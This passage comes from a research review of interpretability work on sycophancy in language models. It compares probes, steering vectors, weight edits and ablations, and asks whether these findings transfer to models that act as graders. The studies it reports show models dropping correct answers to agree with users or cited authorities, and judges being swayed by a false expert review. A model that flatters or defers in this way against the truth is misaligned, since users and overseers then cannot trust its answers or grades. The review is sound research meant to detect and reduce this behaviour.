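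The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Near-perfect opposition would be expected if the analysis first subtracted the overall mean, as principal component analysis does, because the averages of four equal groups then sum to zero. If three of them point the same way, the fourth has to point the opposite way. The three expertise prompts also share an introductory sentence that the bare opinion lacks. And by the last layer, a model about to print one letter may have dropped information it held earlier. It is safer to conclude that claims of expertise hardly affected these models' answers and left little trace at the point of output.

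Grammatical person had a larger effect. Models agreed more when a professor wrote "I believe" than when a message reported a professor's belief ("they believe"), and the same was true at the other levels of expertise. The difference averaged 13.6% and appeared in all seven models. In Llama, both wordings changed the lens's output only from about layer 24, and the first-person wording changed it more. The average activations for the two professor prompts were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.04.

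If first-person and reported opinions push activations in unrelated directions, a direction taken from conversation could miss most of the opinions that graders see. The cosine of −0.04 doesn't show that the directions are unrelated, because it compares whole prompts, including their pronouns and sentence structure. A proper test would compare the shifts in activations that the two kinds of opinion cause, each measured against a prompt with otherwise the same wording but no opinion.

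Opinions that a user attributes to someone else can also sway models more than the user's own. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt. In one, the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. In the other, the user wrote that a Stanford professor had suggested the wrong option was possibly true. The table gives the share of initially right answers that changed to the suggested wrong one. The models answered either directly or after reasoning in writing.

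| Model | "I think", direct | Professor, direct | "I think", reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 50.4% | 14.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 77.3% | 23.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 50.7% | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 83.9% | 8.2% | 20.7% |

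In five of the six models, the professor's reported view overturned more right answers than the user's own. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues kept the claimed expertise fixed and changed the grammar, while Feng and colleagues changed the grammar, the authority and the wording together. Their first-person prompt also ended with "but I'm curious what you think", which invites disagreement. Still, Qwen's jump from 38% to 84% is hard to reconcile with the idea that authority has no effect inside a model of this kind. A named institution may influence a model more than a user's description of themselves. The judges that Brown and colleagues misled with a false expert review also responded to a reported authority.

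Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate these effects better in *BASIL*. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion, with a prediction by an unspecified person, and with the same prediction by "I", the user. Because changes in log-odds add, the total shift is the sum of the effect of anyone's opinion and the extra effect of its being the user's. A sycophancy direction that reflects the effect of any opinion could work in both roles, but one that reflects only the extra effect would matter little in grading, because a typical grading prompt doesn't include the user's own opinion.

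### Reading sycophancy and changing it

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the parts of a model where sycophancy is easiest to detect and change. They gave Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and followed the answers with a user objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The objection named no alternative, so the probe couldn't just learn to recognize a suggested answer. They defined sycophancy as switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after the objection.

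The researchers trained probes on activations from the residual stream, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and the attention heads. The residual stream is the running representation that passes from layer to layer. MLPs transform it separately at each token position, while attention heads copy information between positions, for example from the user's objection to the model's reply. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on the MLPs at about layer 10. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers.

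These probes distinguish replies in which the model retracts its answer ("You are absolutely correct to question me!") from replies in which it defends it. Both classes of example contain the same user objection, so the probes don't detect the user's opinion. A probe could score very well by recognising an apology. The attention heads with the best probes also attended heavily to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic phrases.

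Steering worked best in the attention heads, even though probes on the residual stream detected sycophancy almost perfectly. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
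| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The result is convincing for Llama and weak for Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma went from losing 35 of 86 right answers to losing 31 of 90. The head directions also had some effect on other question sets. On MMLU, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama's fell from 53.4% to 46.7%, but Gemma's barely changed. For Llama on MMLU, the written instruction worked as well as steering.

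Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions with "truthful" directions from earlier work on making models answer accurately. The two had a mean cosine similarity of −0.22 within heads, and their sets of 32 best heads overlapped by 32%. That overlap is limited but larger than chance, since two random sets of 32 from Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads would share about 12%. The directions differed more clearly in their effects on behaviour. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness improved both its first and second answers but didn't change how often it retracted answers, while steering it against sycophancy reduced retractions with little effect on first answers. A grader might similarly need one intervention to detect errors and another to avoid being swayed by a confident note about the answer. The experiment didn't test this, because both models were in the assistant role throughout.

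### Opinions during written reasoning

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and many judges do so before they give a score. A user's stated opinion could determine the answer or score as soon as the model has read the prompt, or it could gain influence as the model reasons. In the first case, a probe at the end of the prompt would be enough to detect the opinion's effect.

Feng and colleagues followed the process in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer because middle layers don't always store information in the format that the last layer uses. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured

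ΔL = score of the answer given without the opinion − score of the suggested answer

A positive ΔL favours the model's independent answer. When the model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, ΔL fell steadily during the reasoning. It rose when reasoning corrected a sycophantic direct answer, and fell from a positive start when reasoning introduced sycophancy. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not fix the outcome in advance.

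Some of this pattern arises because they grouped the examples by final answer, so ΔL had to end on the corresponding side. They also measured a lean towards the suggested answer in the final layer before the model had written anything. The prompt seems to give the model this initial lean, which the reasoning can then strengthen or reverse. The lean was smaller when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but this may only mean that the model was not yet about to name an answer.

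Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the individual sentences that commit a model to the user's view. Four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters held a conversation in which the user shared some personal context and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. Duszenko kept only questions that a model usually got right without this pressure. For each sentence of the reasoning, the model wrote 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it:

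importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with the sentence

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested that tidal waves were the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favoured the right answer by a log-ratio of 5.4, or about 220 to 1, until it wrote a sentence about the village. The log-ratio then fell to −2.4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

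Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Vocabulary could explain part of this, since the word "user" was ten times as common in the sycophantic anchors. Duszenko therefore trained classifiers on the text alone, and the activation probes beat them when the anchors were strong. Because of this control, the result is better evidence of an internal state than results from probes that might only be detecting an apology.

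Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, almost three per response, which is harder to explain. The importance values in a response should add up to the total fall in accuracy, which can't exceed 1, so a response can contain more than two anchors only if accuracy recovers between them. Either the reasoning swings back and forth a lot, or the estimates from 20 continuations are noisy.

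Duszenko also probed the last token of the prompt and, like Feng and colleagues, concluded that sycophancy develops during the reasoning. The anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. A fair comparison of the two roles would therefore have to match positions within the reasoning as well as layers. Otherwise, probing a chatbot halfway through its reasoning and a judge at the end of its prompt could show a difference unrelated to their roles.

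Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for examining its internal representations. In Feng and colleagues' examples where reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the text most often didn't mention the user's suggestion. Where the model stayed or became sycophantic on questions with a right answer, the most common sign was a conclusion that switched to the user's suggestion after reasoning that supported another option or none. Reasoning also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet give up about twice as many right answers as it did without reasoning when a user suggested a wrong one with "I think".

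### Feedback on the user's own work

When a user asks for comments on a poem they wrote, the model has to evaluate the poem and also reply to someone with a stake in the result. Sycophancy-Eval, a 2023 benchmark, has a Feedback setting in which users ask for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and may say that they wrote, like or dislike the work. In the benchmark's Answer setting, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question.

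In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied both settings. They compared each piece of feedback with feedback on the same work without the user's remark, and labelled it sycophantic if the evaluation had shifted in the user's favour. This is close to the subtraction that defines deference in a grader, except that the opinion comes from the person who will read the feedback, and the model writes comments instead of a score.

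Sun, Lu and colleagues group the features of sparse autoencoders into "parcels" that respond to similar texts, 270 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Another language model names each parcel based on the texts that activate it most. In the Feedback setting, parcels named "Social Norm Reasoning" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation" were more active in independent replies, while "Uncertainty Clarification Module" and "Self-Pride Recognition" were more active in sycophantic ones. Broader groupings for judgment and verification were also more active in independent replies, but logical reasoning was slightly more active in sycophantic ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that independent evaluation weakens in sycophantic replies while reasoning ability stays intact.

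The names make this account sound more definite than it is. The activations come from finished replies, so praise and criticism would activate different parcels even if the model had evaluated the work the same way. Gemma-2-2B is also a base model with no training as an assistant.

Detection scores give a better idea of how much the parcels reveal. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply ranks above a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

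| Detector | Gemma-2-2B, Answer | Gemma-2-2B, Feedback | Gemma-2-9B, Answer | Gemma-2-9B, Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 0.685 | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.696 |
| Attention to the user's remark | 0.647 | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.649 |
| Consistency across samples | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.479 | 0.560 |
| Likelihood of the text | 0.571 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.523 |

The parcels detect sycophancy better than the alternatives do, but still poorly, whereas the same method scored about 0.99 at telling refusals of harmful requests from compliance. Steering the parcels reduced sycophancy only slightly. In the Feedback setting, the rate fell from 59.1% to 57.3% in the smaller model and from 63.2% to 60.9% in the larger one. The reductions in the Answer setting were about as small.

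Sun, Lu and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each setting and never tested one on the other, so similar scores don't show that the model uses the same parcels in both. Training a detector on Answer and testing it on Feedback would be an easy first step from conversation towards grading. Feng and colleagues came close to grading by turning 696 Feedback items into a choice between calling an argument well reasoned and calling it flawed, with a user's or professor's opinion attached. They pooled the results with those from moral dilemmas and survey questions, so the opinion's effect on these verdicts alone is unknown.

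### Moving a probe to a new setting

A search found no probe trained on users' opinions in conversation and tested on grading prompts. Papadatos and Freedman's 2024 work on sycophancy probes in reward models may come closest. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested transfer only within the assistant role, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They compared factual sycophancy, where the model accepts a false claim that it had corrected, with opinion sycophancy, where the model gives up a neutral stance and endorses the user's view. They trained a probe on each type and tested each probe on both, using the same measure as in the table above.

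| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probes transferred well in Gemma but badly in Llama, and the steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues matched the examples for topic, grammatical person, the phrasing of the user's objection, number of turns and length. This makes trivial explanations less likely, though they acknowledge that other differences may remain.

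In Llama, a probe trained on both kinds of sycophancy scored 0.92 on each, even though probes trained on one kind hardly transferred to the other. This can happen whenever two signals lie in different directions, because a probe along (1, 1) detects movement along both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe trained on a mixture of conversations and grading prompts could therefore succeed even if the two roles share no representation. Testing for a shared representation requires a probe trained without grading prompts. Even then, a loss of about 0.22 to 0.30 on grading prompts would not by itself show that the change of role was responsible, because Llama's probes lost that much when only the type of sycophancy changed.

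## What steering and ablation change in conversation

A probe can detect sycophancy without showing what causes it, so researchers also steer with the directions they find or ablate them. In 2023, Panickssery tried steering on Llama-2-7B, a base model with no assistant training. The vector came from 5,000 pairs of answers to opinion questions, where one answer matched the user's stated beliefs and the other clashed with them. Adding the vector lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it raised accuracy. Because a vector derived from opinion questions also changed answers to factual ones, a single sycophancy direction seemed plausible. Later experiments have better controls and mostly point to several directions. Like Panickssery's, they test models only in the assistant role.

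### From pairs of answers to a direction

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe every step of the extraction, which they ran on three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each item in their data contains a short biography in which the user reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, followed by a question with two options, A and B. The model processes each prompt twice, first ending in the letter that agrees with the user and then in the other letter. The researchers record the activation at the letter both times, subtract the second from the first and average the differences over 450 items.

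The letter itself could spoil the result. Suppose that the activation for A differs from the activation for B by u on every question, that agreeing with the user adds s, and that A is the agreeing option in a share f of the items. The average difference is then

v = s + (2f − 1)u

If A is the agreeing option in 80% of items, v contains 0.6u, and adding v makes the model favour A whatever the user thinks. Yang and colleagues made A the agreeing option in exactly half the items (f = 0.5), which removes u from v. They then added the direction at each layer in turn on 300 further items and chose the layer with the largest total effect. A second direction, computed from 300 different items in the same format, had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first, so the method gives stable results for prompts of this kind.

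Comparing only very sycophantic replies with very unsycophantic ones can pick up features that have little to do with how sycophantic a reply is. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite a neutral reply to be more sycophantic in three successive steps, and less sycophantic in three others. From the 65,536 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 19, they kept those whose average activation never fell from one step to the next as sycophancy increased. Steering with these features reduced sycophancy more than persona vectors or an instruction in the prompt did. But some of the features also respond to honorific greetings and to submissive characters in role play, so they may partly capture how a model writes when told to flatter, which is of little relevance to a grader that outputs a single digit.

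### Separating agreement from praise

Panickssery's vector could have combined several tendencies. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for three. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true one, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. In their example, a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 gets the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", which contains both sycophantic agreement and praise. They used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. They computed a mean-difference direction for each behaviour.

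In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell from layer 10 onwards, reached 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The early layers apparently encode that a reply agrees with the user, and later layers also encode whether the claim it agrees with is true.

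That later distinction might be about truth rather than sycophancy, because in this data sycophantic agreement is always false and genuine agreement is always true. Steering helps rule this out, since a direction that simply made the model say false things would also make it reject users' true claims, and this hardly happened. The table gives the average effect of steering across all layers, in percentage points.

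| Model | Steered direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
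| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two kinds of agreement are less clearly separate than these figures suggest. Before steering, the model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. A single direction for agreeing with anything would have produced the same results. Given that starting point, adding the direction would raise agreement only with false claims, and subtracting it would lower agreement almost only with true ones.

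Other tests are evidence against a single direction. Steering towards sycophantic agreement still worked after the researchers removed the directions for genuine agreement and praise from the activations. They also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 harder prompts based on TruthfulQA. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation on 49.8% of these, so steering could raise or lower the rate. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. In longer conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement, but the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its stance. There is good evidence for separating praise from agreement, but weaker evidence for separating sycophantic from genuine agreement.

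### Transfer between facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues provide the closest template for a cross-role test. Their probes transferred well between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B but badly in Llama-3.1-8B. They also built a steering vector for each kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other kind.

In Gemma, where the opinion and factual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, each vector changed the rates of both opinion and factual sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive steering. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector changed it by 19, or 32% as much. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11, or half as much.

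A shared direction is unlikely to explain even Llama's partial transfer, because its two vectors had a cosine of −0.11. If a vector's effect depended only on its component along the matching one, a factual vector of equal length would have moved opinion sycophancy about 6 points in the wrong direction. The 19 points must come from something else the vector does, or from the general effect of disturbing the model. Random vectors of the same length would show how much disturbance alone can do. Baez and colleagues also steered at the layer where the matching vectors worked best, which favoured those vectors. A test of transfer from conversation to grading would need random vectors and a search for the layer where the conversation vector works best.

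In Llama, using separate vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy reduced both more than using one vector built from both. With the single vector, the lowest rates the researchers reached before too many replies became unclassifiable were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors at separate strengths, they reached 9% and 7%.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) suggests how facts and opinions can share some components and still need different vectors. Across twelve open models, agreeing with false claims and lying relied on overlapping sets of attention heads. Agreeing with opinions used heads in the same places, but their outputs lay in an orthogonal set of directions. Studies would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether facts and opinions share a mechanism, depending on whether they only located the important heads or compared directions.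 Gemma-3-12B's cosine of 0.84 doesn't fit this account, so the relationship probably varies between models.

### When less sycophancy means less agreement with the truth

A vector that makes a model disagree more will reduce measured sycophancy on any test where the user is wrong. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, therefore presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", or "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. The prompt asked the model to reply casually, as a friend would, starting with yes or no. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this threshold, and five of them were everyday preferences such as tea or coffee.

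The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones, taken at layer 8. On the sycophantic topics, it cut agreement by 88.9% from a starting rate of 93.2%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened, by 14.3% from 95.7%. The difference between these two drops was 74.6 points, compared with only 7.3 for a random vector tested on some of the items.

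The contrast between 89% and 14% overstates how selective the vector was. As Buchan increased the steering strength, agreement fell to 9% on the sycophantic topics and 72% on the facts. In log-odds, those are falls of about 4.9 and 2.2 from the starting rates, so the vector reduced agreement with true statements nearly half as much as agreement with sycophantic ones. Agreement on the facts stayed high partly because it started higher, so it had to drop more before the model became more likely to say no than yes.

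Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, while the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets. This could mean that the model distinguishes two kinds of agreement and that the vector can't target either kind alone. It could also reflect the topics, since most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste. Steering individual attention heads, as Genadi and colleagues did, might be more selective, because the residual stream sums the outputs of many heads.

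Two further prompts bring the experiment closer to grading. The first asked only whether the model agreed with a statement, and the second told it that it was an expert giving an honest assessment of a user's claim. Before any steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93% with the casual prompt, 5% with the first new prompt and 2% with the second. With the first new prompt, adding the vector at half strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Steering could similarly make a grader reject more correct answers even if it had little sycophancy to remove. Buchan reports a fall of only 3% with the casual prompt and suggests that the friendly setting protects true statements. The main experiment doesn't support this well, because the same strength reduced agreement with facts to 78% in that experiment.

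### Option order, steered positions and random vectors

Yang and colleagues had the same problem despite balancing the letters. Two hundred of their 300 test items offered the options "Agree" and "Disagree", and in half of those the user's biography implied that the user would disagree. Steering should have moved the model towards whichever option matched the biography, but in SmolLM3 it mostly moved the model towards "Agree".

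The researchers measured this as the change in log P(A) − log P(B), where A stood for "Agree". Adding the vector at every token position raised the difference by 3.5, and subtracting it lowered the difference by 3.4. When they swapped the options so that "Agree" became B, adding the vector lowered the difference by 1.4. If the effects of word and letter preferences add up, about 2.5 of the original increase came from a preference for the word "Agree" and 1.1 from a preference for the letter A.

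This produced a misleading average. SmolLM3 chose the sycophantic option 83% of the time without steering, 65% with the vector added and 57% with it subtracted, so steering in either direction appeared to make the model less sycophantic. If a model starts at 83% on every item and is pushed 3 log-odds towards "Agree", the rate rises to 99% on the half of the items where agreeing is sycophantic and falls to 20% on the half where disagreeing is, which lowers the average to about 59%. A push towards "Disagree" gives the same average with the two rates swapped.

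Steering only the positions in the model's reply removed most of this push but also most of the effect. SmolLM3's rate moved to 84% with the vector added and 82% with it subtracted. Tülu 3's rate also moved in the expected directions, from 79% to 81% with the vector added and 72% with it subtracted, but OLMo 3's did not. A grading experiment that steers the whole prompt could therefore change how the model reads the rubric and the answer, as well as how it reaches a verdict.

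The vector had larger effects on written replies. Yang and colleagues used 20 prompts in which users asked for approval of weak work, false beliefs or bad plans, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. They did all the steering at layer 15 and gave the random directions the same length as the sycophancy direction.

| Model | Unsteered | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random directions, average of three |
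|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23.0 | 49.5 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 48.5 | 13.8 | 22.5 |

The random directions show that disturbance alone doesn't explain the increases. But every prompt ended by asking the model to agree, so a vector that makes a model say yes would also raise the scores. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, subtracting the direction had a much smaller effect than adding it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a sparse-autoencoder feature. A grading experiment that only subtracts a direction could therefore miss an effect that adding it would reveal.

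### Editing a weight matrix and silencing heads

Steering changes activations while the model runs. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, changed the weights instead. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered from the largest σ to the smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts, each of which multiplies the input's component along v by σ and outputs the result along u. Noël shrank the dominant part of a single matrix in one layer's MLP. This reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Strengthening the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose weights have no single dominant layer of this kind. Buchan's vector also had little effect in a Mistral model, lowering agreement on the sycophantic topics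 only from 96% to 85%.

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* describes a method that selects its target from the weights alone, so badly matched examples can't distort the direction. The test of the method is less reliable because Noël measured sycophancy by making the model choose between fixed answers, the format in which Yang and colleagues found a push towards "Agree". Noël also reports that strong compression damages other abilities, although Gemma-4-E2B became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning. Checking how often the edited models still accept true claims would show how much of the reduction is specific to sycophancy.

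Removing components can also make a model more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model act on its knowledge that a claim is false. A model grading answers could use the same heads to reject wrong ones, and silencing them would then make it more lenient even when the prompt states no opinion.

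### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "sycophancy" for different contrasts, which they measure at different points in the model.

| Study | What defines the direction | Where the activation comes from | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement with a false claim, against other replies | End of the reply's sentence | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
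| Baez and colleagues | Giving way to an objection, against standing firm | End of the conversation | Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Buchan | Disagreeing, against agreeing | Last token before the reply | Llama-3-8B |
| Yang and colleagues | The option that fits the user's biography, against the other option | The answer letter | SmolLM3-3B, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B |
| Noël | Dominant part of a weight matrix | No examples needed | Eleven models |

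Depth may partly explain why Buchan found one broad agreement direction and Vennemeyer and colleagues found two. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, a quarter of the way through. At a similar depth in Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, sycophantic and genuine agreement had only just begun to separate, so a vector from there would probably affect both. Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Buchan's vector was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

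The results also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues used the same procedure on Gemma and Llama and got opposite results. Their Llama result conflicts with Panickssery's, in which an opinion vector affected factual answers in an older Llama. Panickssery steered near the end of the network and measured overall accuracy on questions about misconceptions. No user objected to a correct answer in that test, so lower accuracy would not show that the model had become more willing to give way.

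*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes dividing sycophancy further, into three modes, across 948 situations. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onwards. This result is convincing only if it holds on situations left out of training, because a linear classifier can split 948 points into almost any groups in a space with thousands of dimensions.

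### Where the direction comes from

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people reward agreeable replies when they compare a model's outputs, so the model learns to produce more of them. The earlier finding that human feedback amplifies sycophancy in reasoning models fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues tested it by measuring three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training. Models first learn to predict text, then imitate example responses in supervised fine-tuning, and then learn from people's or models' preferences in preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

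Which stage gets the blame depends on the behaviour and on how researchers measure it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish how firmly a model holds its answer from how hard a claim pushes against it:

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The model switches to the suggested answer only if a claim reduces the lead by at least its original size. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim reduces it by 1.5, while its fine-tuned version has a lead of 3 and the same claim reduces it by 2. The base model switches and the fine-tuned model does not, even though the claim has more influence on the fine-tuned model.

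Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of open models and found two behaviours that arise at different stages of training. Base models, which had learned only to predict text, already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and they deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. They mostly did not drop an answer after a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", a behaviour that appeared after later training. When the objection also named another answer, most of the models with later training abandoned answers they held firmly about as often as answers they held loosely.

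Results from Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their base models switched away from right answers after 59% to 78% of rebuttals, and their fine-tuned models did so after 51% to 61%. But their rebuttals named a wrong answer and often gave invented evidence for it. The prompt for the base models also ended in "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. The base models may also have been less confident in their answers.

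A direction taken from users' opinions in the prompt is a better candidate for transfer to grading than one taken from replies to objections, because a reviewer's note is also a claim in the prompt, while most grading tasks have no equivalent of an objection to a stated answer. Yao and colleagues measured only answer probabilities, so their results don't show that the two behaviours use different directions.

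Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of their direction in the training data. They ran each training example through the finished model, averaged the activations over the response, and measured how far the result lay along the sycophancy direction, relative to the average example. Fine-tuning data and preference data both scored 0.025 in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model came from fine-tuning. Preference training still favours the direction, because the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one on average in all three models.

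Some of the highest-scoring data cast doubt on whether the direction measures sycophancy. In both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of school-level mathematics problems, often about named people. In a typical example, the response calculates what Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his children to the pool, which is not sycophantic. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring text often contains names and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly style. The ranking of datasets also barely correlated with the ranking from the base model's own direction in Tülu 3 (0.18), although the correlation was 0.91 in OLMo 3. The analysis is better evidence about where models learn this style than about where they learn to defer.

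*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* fine-tuned models on 1,000 sycophantic responses mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, and added the sycophancy direction to the activations during training. When the researchers stop adding the direction after training, the model can be less sycophantic than one trained normally on the same data. Subtracting the direction during training can have the opposite effect. The researchers' explanation is that the added direction already supplies some of the sycophancy the examples call for, so the weights need to learn less of it. The result suggests that the direction affects what the model learns, whereas projecting training data onto it shows only a correlation.

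### What each direction predicts for a grader

Suppose a researcher subtracts one of these directions from a model while it grades answers, first with no note and then with a note saying that an expert approved the answer. If the direction means the same thing in grading as in conversation, the predictions are as follows.

| Direction subtracted | No note | Note of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with claims the model knows to be false | No change | Fewer wrong answers accepted, right ones unaffected |
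| Agreement in general, or saying yes | Fewer right and wrong answers accepted | The same fall, with the note as influential as before |
| Deference to a claim in the prompt | No change | The note loses influence on right and wrong answers |
| Praise | Same verdict, cooler comments | Same verdict, cooler comments |
| Giving way to an objection | No change | No change, unless a student later contests the mark |

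Noël's edit doesn't yield a clear prediction about grades. It changes the weights for every prompt, but its effect on a grade depends on how far the activations in a grading prompt point along v₁.

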